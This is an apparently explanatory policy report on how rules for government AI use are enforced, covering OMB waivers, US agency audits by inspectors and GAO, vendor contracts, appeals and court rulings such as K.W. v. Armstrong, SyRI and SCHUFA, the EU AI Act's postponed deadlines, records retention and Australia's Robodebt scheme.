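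A waiver lets an agency openly skip a required practice. The agency's Chief AI Officer can grant one if following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights. For example, six more months of testing on a flood-warning tool could leave people without warnings during the storm season. The officer can also grant a waiver if the practice would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A benefits agency with a large backlog might request a waiver for this reason, and its own Chief AI Officer would decide whether the backlog was serious enough.

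The officer must assess the risks of the particular system in writing, report the waiver and the supporting evidence to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and recertify the waiver every year. OMB doesn't have to approve the waiver, and M-25-21 doesn't provide for it to lapse if the officer fails to recertify it.

An agency without a waiver must "safely discontinue" a non-compliant use, but this applies only to the AI functionality, so the benefits agency would switch off the flags and keep the rest of its claims software. OMB sets no time limit for the shutdown. Hospital staff who depend on a diagnostic tool may need some weeks to replace it, but an agency that simply wants to keep a tool could give the same reason for delay. The Chief AI Officer oversees compliance and OMB can ask questions, but the system keeps running if neither acts.

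### How the April 2026 deadline went

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the 3 April deadline for documenting the minimum practices, and checked their inventories. Five of the replies can be compared with what those agencies published.

| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory contained |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | All practices were in place, and it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, which removes personal details from records |
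| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses |
| NASA | It had removed non-compliant uses, and its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Unfinished monitoring protocols and no completed independent review for that use |
| State | It had not decommissioned any uses | One high-impact pilot now retired; no information about an appeal process for the other two high-impact uses |
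| General Services Administration | It had not had to terminate any use for non-compliance | No risk levels for any use |

NASA's case is the clearest contradiction. Monitoring and independent review are required, so the agency should have stopped the use or obtained a waiver. The State Department has a better possible defence, because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate", but the department would need to explain why an appeal was inappropriate for each use. Outsiders could not tell which of the General Services Administration's AI uses were subject to the duty to discontinue.

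The Department of Labor reported that it had done what OMB ordered, but its statement did not give the number of uses it had stopped. Veterans Affairs published information about each of its 90 uses for the public to examine. A completed field doesn't prove that the testing was good, but it gives readers a specific answer to question.

Three other agencies, the National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration, had nothing to document because they had identified no high-impact uses. At least five departments neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory: Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, and Homeland Security. FedScoop reported no sanction against any of them.

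Homeland Security's silence mattered most because its high-impact uses of AI include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph a person and compare the image with a biometric database. The department had been operating under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024, under the Biden administration's version of the rules.

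Homeland Security updated its inventory in July, but outsiders could check less than before about the traveller identity tool whose risk information it erased.

FedScoop described the Department of Energy as "one of the only agencies" with a waiver in use. The waiver excused the department from the independent review for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that draws lessons from relevant documents. Energy had classed the tool as not high-impact, so the review was not required anyway.

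The scarcity of waivers may mean that agencies are meeting the requirements, but NASA's inventory had a gap and no reported waiver to cover it. Relabeling a use or returning it to pilot status is also easier than issuing a waiver, which the Chief AI Officer must report to OMB within 30 days and defend again each year. Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could indicate how well agencies are carrying out the rules. A published waiver at least identifies the missing safeguard and the official who approved its absence.

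### What inspectors found at the Department of Agriculture

Inspectors general are independent watchdogs inside American departments who can ask officials for the documents behind an AI inventory entry. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), published on 12 May, examined the 82 AI uses that the department listed as operational in its 2024 inventory. It found that 73 of them (89%) had gone into use without an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's decision that an IT system may run despite its remaining security risks. Two of the other nine lacked required documents in the department's security database.

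The authorisation requirement predates the AI rules. USDA's regulation dates from 2014 and covers all its IT systems, including contractors' cloud services. OMB keeps authorisation separate from risk acceptance for AI, so an official could accept the risk that the benefits model sends wrongful letters while nobody had approved the security of the computers that run it.

The finding means that the department's leaders had no assurance, through the process they required, that security controls were in place for the 73 tools. It does not mean that the tools were insecure or harmed anyone. The inspectors warned of possible data breaches but did not report one. Some of the products may also have passed a different security assessment, a possibility USDA allowed for in its reply.

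The inspectors also chose eight uses that looked high-impact from their descriptions, and asked for the documents behind their classification. The office of the chief information officer had not performed or documented the required reviews. The eight were not a random sample, so they are weak evidence about the other 74. But a department that does not classify its riskiest-looking tools cannot know which ones need testing, human oversight or an appeal process.

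USDA had met four of the seven requirements in M-25-21 that the inspectors reviewed. It had appointed a Chief AI Officer and produced the documents that outsiders look for: a compliance plan, an AI strategy and a yearly inventory. It had not updated its internal policies, written a policy on generative AI or put the minimum practices in place for high-impact uses, all of which would change how its staff chose and ran AI. The inspectors blamed a process that prioritized introducing AI over security and governance.

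The finding calls for some caution because the inspectors finished their fieldwork in March, shortly before the April deadline, and used the 2024 inventory, as the next one did not appear until January 2026. Still, they discussed the results with officials on 23 April, and the department agreed with the finding. USDA is unlikely to have introduced all the missing practices in the meantime.

The inspectors could not verify that the inventory was complete, because it relied entirely on annual reports from the people responsible for each use. They warned that this could hide "shadow AI", tools that employees use without the IT department's approval. The inventory included the 73 unauthorised uses, but if an employee pasted claimants' records into a free chatbot, that use might not be recorded anywhere.

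USDA's compliance plan would not have closed this gap. USDA promised to look for AI in systems that already had an authorisation to operate, which would help find AI that a vendor had added to approved software but would miss uses that had never gone through authorisation. The inspectors recorded that USDA had met its duty to develop a plan, although its practice differed greatly from that plan.

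Officials accepted all four of the inspectors' recommendations and gave target dates:

- by 30 June 2026, a checklist for every IT purchase, with the Chief AI Officer or a delegate able to refuse it
- by 30 September 2026, a rule requiring a standard impact assessment for every AI use
- by 31 December 2026, a review of existing policies, with updates where needed
- by 31 December 2026, a process for assessing security and risk when a system gains AI functions

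The checklist could be the most effective of these because it comes before the department spends the money. But the USDA Office of Inspector General told officials that it needed no further response. Officials close the recommendations by sending their evidence to the department's own chief financial officer, so another part of USDA decides whether the work is finished.

### Ten uses at the Department of Defense

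The Department of Defense is exempt from several of these controls, including the requirement to inventory individual AI uses for OMB. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, for which OMB refers agencies to other policies, including the Defense Department's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022. The Pathway divides the department's work on making AI safe and trustworthy, which it calls "Responsible AI," into 64 efforts. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that 29 of them were still incomplete in April 2026.

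That figure comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. Auditors surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, about one AI use each, with uses including automatic target recognition and AI agents. They asked about six tenets from a 2021 memorandum, which cover matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring.

Seven of the ten respondents expected someone to continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would. Four said that none of their system's requirements matched the tenets. Six had identified risks in using the system in operations and four had not. Those four may have harmless tools, or they may not have searched thoroughly for risks.

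However, all ten projects had taken at least one step towards governing their systems, and nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some projects were at an early stage. A team that has not settled its design may not know who will monitor the finished system, but that excuse is much weaker once soldiers depend on the system.

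GAO cautioned that the ten uses do not represent the department. Officials had counted 378 AI uses by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey therefore covered less than 3% of the known uses. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The answers are also fairly old. Respondents gave them between June and August 2025, though GAO updated its summaries of the uses to March 2026.

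The survey is more useful for explaining how the safeguards failed. Some difficulties were practical. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the full GAO report, describes a Marine Corps response that the department's tools for responsible AI were not available on classified networks, so classified projects could not use them. It also describes an Air Force response that vendors were not transparent about their proprietary models' data, algorithms or other characteristics.

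The offices that should have helped were also short of staff. The department authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023 but had filled only three by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council where different parts of the department discuss these problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that gap. In August 2025, the department also moved the chief AI office down a level, so its head now reports to an under secretary instead of directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

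GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter with defined roles and a meeting schedule, and that it deal with the staff shortage. The department agreed by email to both recommendations. It had carried out neither by 22 October, but only eight days had passed. Neither recommendation requires anyone to monitor the three systems in doubt or to rewrite the requirements for the other four.

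### Why auditors rarely compel

GAO and the inspectors general can demand documents, publish what they find and recommend changes, but agency leaders decide whether to act. It is easy for those leaders to agree with a recommendation. USDA accepted all four recommendations it received, the Department of Defense accepted both of the ones it received, and the four agencies in GAO's review of AI purchases also agreed with theirs.

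Some GAO recommendations lead to change. GAO advised the Department of Defense to review its AI strategy regularly, and the department set out a yearly review process in March 2024. GAO judged that this met the intent of its recommendation. Other recommendations remain open, including earlier advice to define who is responsible for AI work and for managing the AI workforce. In its October report, GAO therefore suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act. Congress can turn the advice into law, but GAO cannot compel either Congress or the department to act.

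The incentive can be put as a simple calculation. If a failure has a chance *p* of coming to light and costs an agency's leaders *c* when it does, then:

expected cost of ignoring the rule = *p* × *c*

Auditors raise the chance that a violation is discovered. But if discovery brings only a week of bad publicity, leaders may still prefer certain discovery to hiring the 14 caseworkers that the benefits model needs. Discovery is even less of a deterrent where leaders openly prefer speed. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported.

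Audits also take time. GAO worked on the Defense report from September 2024 to October 2026. In a shorter period, the number of AI uses at 11 agencies nearly doubled, from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An agency's AI systems may therefore have changed by the time an audit is finished.

Giving auditors the power to switch systems off would weaken their independence. An auditor who stopped the benefits model would share responsibility for the overpayments it no longer found, and could hardly judge that decision impartially later. It makes more sense for auditors to report and for someone with authority over the programme to act on their findings. OMB could do this by requiring proof of compliance before it supported further spending on a tool, and Congress could attach the same condition to the funding.

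Publicity still has some effect. Without the inspectors, nobody outside USDA would have known about the 73 unauthorised uses, and the department would not have given dates for fixing its process. Military Times reported that three senators wrote to the Pentagon in September, concerned that it was putting AI adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance. Such letters are not binding, but officials who ignore one may have to explain why at the next budget hearing.

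### What a contract adds

An agency has more direct power over a vendor than an auditor has over an agency. The agency can withhold payment where the contract allows, decline to renew the contract, or end it. Losing money gives the vendor a reason to fix a fault, which a critical report might not do.

In M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget recommends contract terms that make this power usable. Agencies should keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements to it, such as cleaning and labelling. They should consider terms that prevent dependence on one vendor and provide for performance monitoring and continuous improvement. Contracts should also stop vendors from training commercial products on an agency's non-public data without its express permission.

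For the benefits model, the contract could limit the share of correct claims that the model flags and let the agency recheck that share every month on claims the vendor has never seen. If the model exceeded the limit, the agency could suspend payment until the vendor fixed it. If two repairs failed, the agency could end the contract and take its claims records and the logs in a format that another product could read. The agency needs the monthly test to prove a breach, and it may need the data to move to a rival.

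An agency's right to leave a contract gives it much less leverage when leaving is difficult. If a replacement would cost as much as three years of fees and staff no longer know how to select claims by hand, the vendor can reasonably expect the agency to tolerate a poor model. Agencies therefore need to negotiate exit terms before they sign, while vendors are still competing for the work.

Contracts are also a limited form of enforcement because they give the agency rights against the vendor but do not oblige the agency to use them. If the programme director likes the savings and does not count the wrongful letters, nobody will use those rights. A tool that the agency built itself has no vendor to penalise. When officials set the wrong threshold or give caseworkers 30 seconds per claim, the vendor may have delivered exactly what the contract required.

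Vendors can also use contracts to restrict governments, by setting conditions on how their models may be used. The Pentagon wants fewer such conditions. GAO says the department's January 2026 strategy calls for it to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications. There is a democratic argument for this, since voters can remove the government and did not elect the vendor. But a vendor that objected to a lawful use would have no contractual way to stop it, and the decision would go back to the department, whose oversight office had filled three of its ten posts.

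## Enforcement from outside: appeals, courts and regulators

A claimant who receives a wrongful repayment letter can appeal to the agency, sue it or, in some countries, complain to a regulator.

### Appealing to the agency

Under M-25-21, people affected by AI-enabled decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". The Office of Management and Budget doesn't explain when that is, so agencies decide in cases that aren't obvious. An appeal would make little sense for a model that schedules bridge inspections, since the schedule isn't a decision about any individual, but would clearly be appropriate for a letter telling someone to repay money.

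The memorandum also sets no time limit for a "timely" review and doesn't tell agencies to suspend a decision during the review, so a claimant could face months of deductions before winning.

Agencies may extend an existing appeals process, as long as it doesn't burden the individual unnecessarily. On appeal, the claimant can supply payslips that the agency never had, which gives the reviewer an advantage over the caseworker who approved the letter. But a process designed for occasional mistakes may not work well if a model makes thousands of them.

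Appeals also correct only the errors that people contest:

share of wrongful letters corrected = share of recipients who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If the benefits model's flag alone triggers the letter, the agency sends 4,950 wrongful demands a month. If one in five recipients appeals and reviewers rule in favor of 90% of them, the agency corrects 891 letters and leaves 4,059 in place. Perfect reviewers would correct only 99 more, while doubling the number of appeals would correct another 891. A clearer letter and a simpler appeal form could therefore help more than better reviewers.

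The agency has little financial reason to encourage appeals, because relying on them saves staff time only if most people don't appeal. At an hour each, 990 appeals take 990 hours, while checking every flag before posting takes about 1,917. If all 4,950 people appealed, the appeals would take 4,950 hours.

### What the no-rights clause means in court

M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, according to its own text. This statement appears in a footnote about what should happen if a court blocks part of the memorandum. Proving a breach is therefore not enough for a claimant. An agency that skipped the testing, the impact assessment and the independent review would have broken an instruction from the President's budget office, but the memorandum gives the claimant no right to enforce that instruction.

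A reasonable argument for such a clause is that officials would probably write vaguer rules for themselves if every missing form could lead to a lawsuit. But the clause also prevents the people with the most reason to enforce the safeguards from doing so directly.

A claim has to rest on other law, but the memorandum may still be useful as evidence. A claimant's lawyer can ask why the agency skipped a test that the government itself considers a minimum. The lawyer may also have learned of the system from a published inventory or waiver.

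In the United States, due process is the main possible basis for challenging a government's use of AI in court. The Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking away a person's property without a fair procedure, and courts treat a benefit to which someone is legally entitled as property. Under administrative law, courts can also set aside a federal agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers.

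Discrimination law is harder to use against a model. A claimant might need to show that it wrongly flags 9% of one group and 4% of everyone else, but can't work out either figure from their own file. Under the Constitution, the claimant generally also has to prove that the agency meant to discriminate, although some statutes, including those on employment, cover unintended discriminatory effects.

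In Europe, much of the outside enforcement of rules on government AI happens under data protection law. The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions.

### Idaho's budget tool

In March 2016, the US District Court for the District of Idaho decided *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, a case that shows how due process can apply to the design of a tool. The plaintiffs were adults with developmental disabilities who received care at home through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In 2011, Idaho's health department told them it was cutting their annual budgets. The ACLU, a civil liberties group whose Idaho branch represents the plaintiffs, says that when their lawyers asked how the department had calculated the figures, Medicaid officials replied that this was a trade secret.

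An assessor visited each person and filled in a form about needs such as eating, dressing and nursing. Software then calculated the budget. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, and adjusted further for other answers.

The department had built this tool from the records of 3,512 participants. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly erroneous, and others had missing data or unbelievable figures, including one budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records, or 21% of the original set. (The court put the loss at 66%, apparently counting from what remained after the first discard.) One region was substantially underrepresented.

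The department argued that the final sample was still statistically significant. The court replied that so many known errors suggested that there were others and that quality control was poor. The department estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, or hundreds of people in a programme of about 3,600. The department also pointed out that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget, but the court rejected this argument because an adequate average doesn't help the people whose budgets are too small.

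Officials had once checked the tool's figures by hand when asked to reconsider them, and 62% of the reconsidered budgets rose. The error rate for all budgets was probably lower, since people with good reason to object would have been more likely to ask. The department had abolished this step and had never checked how many people received too little. Litigation can also delay the testing that plaintiffs want. A programme manager testified that the department had intended to test the tool regularly but stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began.

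The appeals process was also weak. Officials could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which nobody had defined, and they did not explain their refusals. At the next stage, a hearing officer could send a case back but not change the budget. A service coordinator testified that none of her clients could appeal without help, yet 859 participants had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative at home. The department also barred participants from using the assessor's scoring booklet at hearings because a publisher held the copyright.

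To decide whether this procedure was fair, the court weighed three factors from a 1976 Supreme Court case, *Mathews v. Eldridge*:

- how much the person stands to lose
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how far better safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interests, including the cost of those safeguards

The participants could lose care they needed to live at home, and the risk of error was high. Written standards would cost something to draft but could make hearings quicker. The publisher had a legitimate concern about its booklet, but the department could address it by releasing only the relevant pages under a protective order. The court held that both the appeals process and the tool violated due process, the tool because it was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily.

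The plaintiffs had less success with discrimination law. They argued that Idaho imposed budget limits on them that other disabled people did not face, but the court dismissed this claim because the law set the same limit for a programme serving aged and disabled people.

An earlier injunction had restored the plaintiffs' budgets. The court now gave the department 90 days to produce four plans: to let participants use the scoring booklet in appeals, to find each participant a suitable representative, to define "health and safety", and to improve the tool and test it regularly. The court did not design a better tool because the two sides' experts disagreed about how to do so.

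This is much more than most individual appeals achieve, but it took a class action. The court awarded the plaintiffs about $400,000 in legal fees for four years' work, with more to come, which is more than anyone could spend to dispute one repayment letter.

The remedy has also been slow. The parties settled in 2016, but the state still had no fair new system, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025. According to the same page, the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work. The state also considered another assessment tool, whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. A federal magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual throughout the process, including during appeals, "defies logic", according to the ACLU of Idaho.

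### SyRI and the right to privacy

The Idaho plaintiffs had to show that a particular tool was unreliable, while claimants in the Netherlands stopped a fraud detection system by challenging the legislation that authorized it.

The Dutch government used SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) to look for fraud in social benefits, allowances and taxes. According to the Hague District Court's judgment, five organisations and two individuals sued, including a lawyers' human rights committee, the campaign group Privacy First and a national council of benefit clients.

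The Hague District Court found in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) that the legislation violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that detecting fraud was a "pressing social need", according to OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states*. But they found that the legislation did not strike a "fair balance" between that aim and the intrusion into people's privacy. They held that the government had a special responsibility for this balance because it was introducing new technology so quickly. They also gave weight to SyRI's lack of transparency.

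The law report in Dommering's *Annotatie NJ 2020/386* (2020) classifies the remedy as a declaration that the legislation was not binding. This remedy is broader than Idaho's because it removes the legal basis for a whole system, and no one has to prove the system's error rate. Even an accurate system could fail the same test if the government kept its workings secret.

The privacy argument has limits. A government can respond with a new law that includes better safeguards, and a ruling on legislation doesn't by itself return money to anyone the system wrongly flagged. American claimants can't rely on the European Convention.

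### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A ruling by the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), makes it harder for an agency to avoid this restriction by having an official approve whatever the system produces.

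*OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023) began when a German woman was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held. It told her her credit score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal the factors it used or their weights. It also argued that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a German court, which referred the case to the CJEU.

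The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone, because SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank would not have known how the score was calculated.

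The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that EU or national law authorises. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain safeguards, including people's rights to human intervention, to put their case and to challenge the result. The organisation must also use suitable statistical methods, minimise errors and prevent discrimination.

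The CJEU interpreted the law and left the German court to decide whether a German statute on credit scoring met these conditions, so the judgment did not itself give the woman her data.

For the benefits model, the ruling makes the caseworkers' actual behaviour important. A court could find that the agency drew strongly on the model, and that the flag was the real decision, if caseworkers approved nearly every flag. That finding would be much less likely if they read the files and rejected six flags in seven. Near-automatic refusals are an easy case, but the CJEU set no percentage for deciding harder ones.

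It is also uncertain how far the ruling covers an agency that builds and uses its own model. The CJEU relied partly on the gap that arises when one organisation calculates a score and another acts on it. An agency that does both has all the information and could explain the result itself.

The European test, like the American "principal basis" test, depends on how much the AI's output contributes to a decision. But in Europe, the person affected can ask a judge to overrule the agency's view of how much it did.

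A European government can still automate repayment letters if it passes a suitable law. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring for fraud and tax evasion as a possible purpose of such a law. But the safeguards have to be in legislation, so a claimant can rely on them in court.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act will give claimants more information about high-risk systems. Under Article 26, public bodies that use these systems must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the systems, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

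Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers decisions that officials make with a system's help as well as solely automated ones. The benefits agency would have to explain how the flag contributed to the decision even if a caseworker approved the letter.

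Anyone who suspects a breach of the Act can complain to the market surveillance authority, which can investigate and require corrections. Complaining costs a claimant much less than suing. But the authority's task is to enforce the Act, so it may order the agency to fix the model without deciding whether a particular person owes money.

Some complaints will go to a different regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the AI Office has exclusive power to supervise an AI system when the same company develops both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Exceptions include systems that police and border authorities use. The AI Office can inspect premises and impose fines.

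The Act lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine public bodies. The case against fines is that taxpayers would pay them, and the money might come out of the same budget that funds benefits. But a fine gets the attention of a programme director who has ignored reports, and an exemption would give agencies weaker incentives to comply than companies that use the same product. A country that exempts its agencies will have to rely more on orders to correct or stop a system.

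The 2026 amendments postponed many of these duties.

| Date | What must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, including those for systems that interact directly with people |
| 2 December 2027 | New high-risk systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including benefits, employment and policing |
| 2 August 2028 | New high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |
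| 2 August 2030 | High-risk systems for public authorities that were on the market before the rules applied |
| 31 December 2030 | AI components of certain large EU databases, such as the Schengen Information System |

The European Commission wanted the high-risk dates to depend on whether technical standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so another delay would require another amendment.

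Legal summaries differ on which AI systems the 2030 deadline for public authorities covers. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) applies it to any AI system intended for public authorities. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) from FPF, a privacy think tank, limits it to high-risk systems, which better fits the provision the timeline cites.

This longer period can also cover copies that an agency buys later. According to Cuatrecasas, if a provider places just one unit of a model on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling more units without the additional obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A benefits agency could therefore apparently buy a 2027 design in 2029 and use it without the high-risk duties until August 2030.

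The postponement covers the main rules for high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation is in a later chapter, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it is unclear whether a claimant could use it before December 2027. The delay does not cover the transparency duties for systems that interact directly with people, such as a benefits chatbot, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

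Until the high-risk rules apply, the GDPR still gives most claimants stronger protection. The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which could change this. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that these amendments are still under negotiation.

### When the records are missing

A right to challenge a decision is of little use if nobody can reconstruct how the decision was made. The Idaho plaintiffs filed thousands of pages, and much of their case against the tool came from the department's own data and its analyst's testimony. If the department had deleted its work on the 3,512 records, the plaintiffs might only have suspected that the budgets were wrong.

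The National Archives gave American agencies new advice on 21 August 2026 in its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Agencies may destroy federal records only under an approved schedule, but using an AI platform does not in itself create a record. Whether AI material becomes a record depends on what the agency does with it, such as relying on it for a decision, sharing it or saving it in an agency system.

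The table applies the guidance to a hypothetical repayment decision.

| Material | Likely status | What a claimant could use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score that the agency saved in the case file and used | Record | To show what the agency relied on |
| AI summary from which the caseworker wrote the decision | Possibly an "intermediary" record, which the agency may destroy once the decision exists | To show that the caseworker never saw a key payslip |
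| Log that stays inside the AI platform | Not a record merely because the platform keeps it | To find other claimants with the same error |
| Model that the agency built or commissioned | Record | To run the claim again |
| Unmodified commercial model | Not a record | To run the claim again |

Agencies have good reasons not to keep everything. Employees ask AI tools many trivial questions, and a permanent log of them would be expensive to search and would intrude on staff privacy. Agencies have never had to keep every rough note. But the National Archives also tells agencies that their policies must protect the legal and financial rights of people affected by government action, which supports keeping anything that led to a repayment demand.

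But each agency decides what counts as a record, and it often has to decide before anyone has complained. It may destroy "transitory" records, those it needs for less than 180 days, as soon as it no longer needs them. This category excludes anything needed for legal or financial obligations, so a score that led to a debt shouldn't qualify. But an official could treat the AI summary as a draft and delete it the day the letter goes out. A claimant who appeals months later could then no longer show that the summary left out her second employer.

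If an agency uses a commercial model and the vendor replaces it in March, the agency may be unable to rerun a claim from January, even if it kept the whole case file. The EU AI Act's six-month minimum retention period for logs could also expire before a claimant finds a lawyer.

Missing evidence can also hurt the agency. The Idaho court held the lack of testing against the department. Parties to American lawsuits must also preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a case, a duty the National Archives guidance does not address. But the agency may have lawfully deleted the summary before a claimant threatens to sue.

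The benefits agency could prevent most of this with one retention rule. For every flagged claim, the agency would keep the log entry, everything the caseworker saw and the caseworker's reasons until the time limits for appeals and lawsuits had passed. Its contract would require the vendor to keep old versions of the model available for the same period.

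## Whether the rules reduce failed deployments

An agency can fill in every form and still launch a system that harms people, so completed assessments and published inventories are weak evidence that the rules work. Better evidence would show that failures were fewer or smaller than they would have been without the rules. A deployment fails if the live system causes wrongful decisions or other harm, if it breaks the law, or if the agency withdraws it because it does not work.

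The harm that a government's systems do in a year is roughly:

harm = *N* × *p* × *h* × *t*

*N* is the number of systems in use, *p* is the chance that a system fails during the year, *h* is the harm a failed system does each day, and *t* is the number of days before someone stops it. Testing before launch should reduce *p*. A daily cap on repayment letters reduces *h*, while monitoring and appeals can reduce *t*. A simple count of failures would not show the reductions in *h* and *t*.

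### Why the evidence is hard to collect

Governments have no common count of failed deployments, and estimates of how many people a single failure harmed can differ. Michigan's automated unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused at least 20,000 people, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) puts the number at about 40,000.

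Good rules can also raise the number of recorded failures. An agency that monitors its systems will find faults that a careless agency misses, and each bad system it withdraws counts as another failure.

The total number of failures could stay the same even if the rules work, because adoption has grown at the same time as the rules. The number of AI uses at 11 American agencies nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. If the rules halved the chance of failure while the number of systems doubled, the total would not change.

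Agencies also decide which of their AI uses count as high-impact. Suppose an agency has 100 high-impact uses, of which ten fail. If it relabels the 20 riskiest as not high-impact, including five of those that fail, the failure rate in the high-impact category drops from 10% to about 6%, although the same number of people are harmed.

Prevented failures leave few records. If a reviewer talks colleagues out of a bad idea at the first meeting, the idea never reaches an inventory.

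A fair evaluation would compare agencies that have the rules with similar agencies that do not, before and after the rules begin. If failures fell from ten to six per 100 systems in the first group and from ten to eight in the second, the rules could account for two of the four failures avoided in the first group. Europe's staggered deadlines might allow this comparison, but an agency could rush its riskiest systems into use before the deadline, which would make the later systems look safer than they are.

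There may also be too few systems to compare. If 5% of systems fail without the rules and 2.5% fail with them, a study would need about 900 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. American agencies reported only about 430 high-impact uses for 2025. Split into two groups of 215, these would be enough to detect a fall from 5% to about 0.5%, which is a larger fall than anyone could reasonably expect.

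Academic research also has gaps. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 highly cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025. They tried to sort the systems studied into five types: hand-coded rules, learned models that people can read, learned models that people cannot read, general-purpose models, and agents. Fifty of the papers (55%) gave too little detail to classify their systems. No paper in the sample studied agents, although newer papers have had less time to collect the citations needed for inclusion.

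The missing detail matters because a control may work on one type of system and not on another. Reading the code can expose a bad rule in a hand-coded system, but it reveals little about how a language model will answer. Rystrøm and colleagues also found that 41% of the papers contained at least one conclusion broader than the system studied could support. One such conclusion was enough for a paper to be counted, so the figure does not mean that 41% of the papers are wrong. But an official who reads that "human review improves AI decisions" may be unable to tell whether the finding applies to the agency's own tool.

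Without good comparisons, the best available evidence comes from individual cases. These can show which controls were missing when a system failed and, occasionally, which control stopped a system.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with tax records to find people who had earned more than they reported. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but Robodebt took the total an employer had paid them over a longer period and spread it evenly across the fortnights.

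Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefits in the second half, truthfully reporting no income. If her employer's record covers the full year, averaging gives her A$500 in each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, the system calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight and sends her a demand for A$2,600 that she does not owe.

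The Robodebt scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to official inquiry figures cited in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion. A further settlement that a court approved in June 2026 raised the total to about A$2.4 billion.

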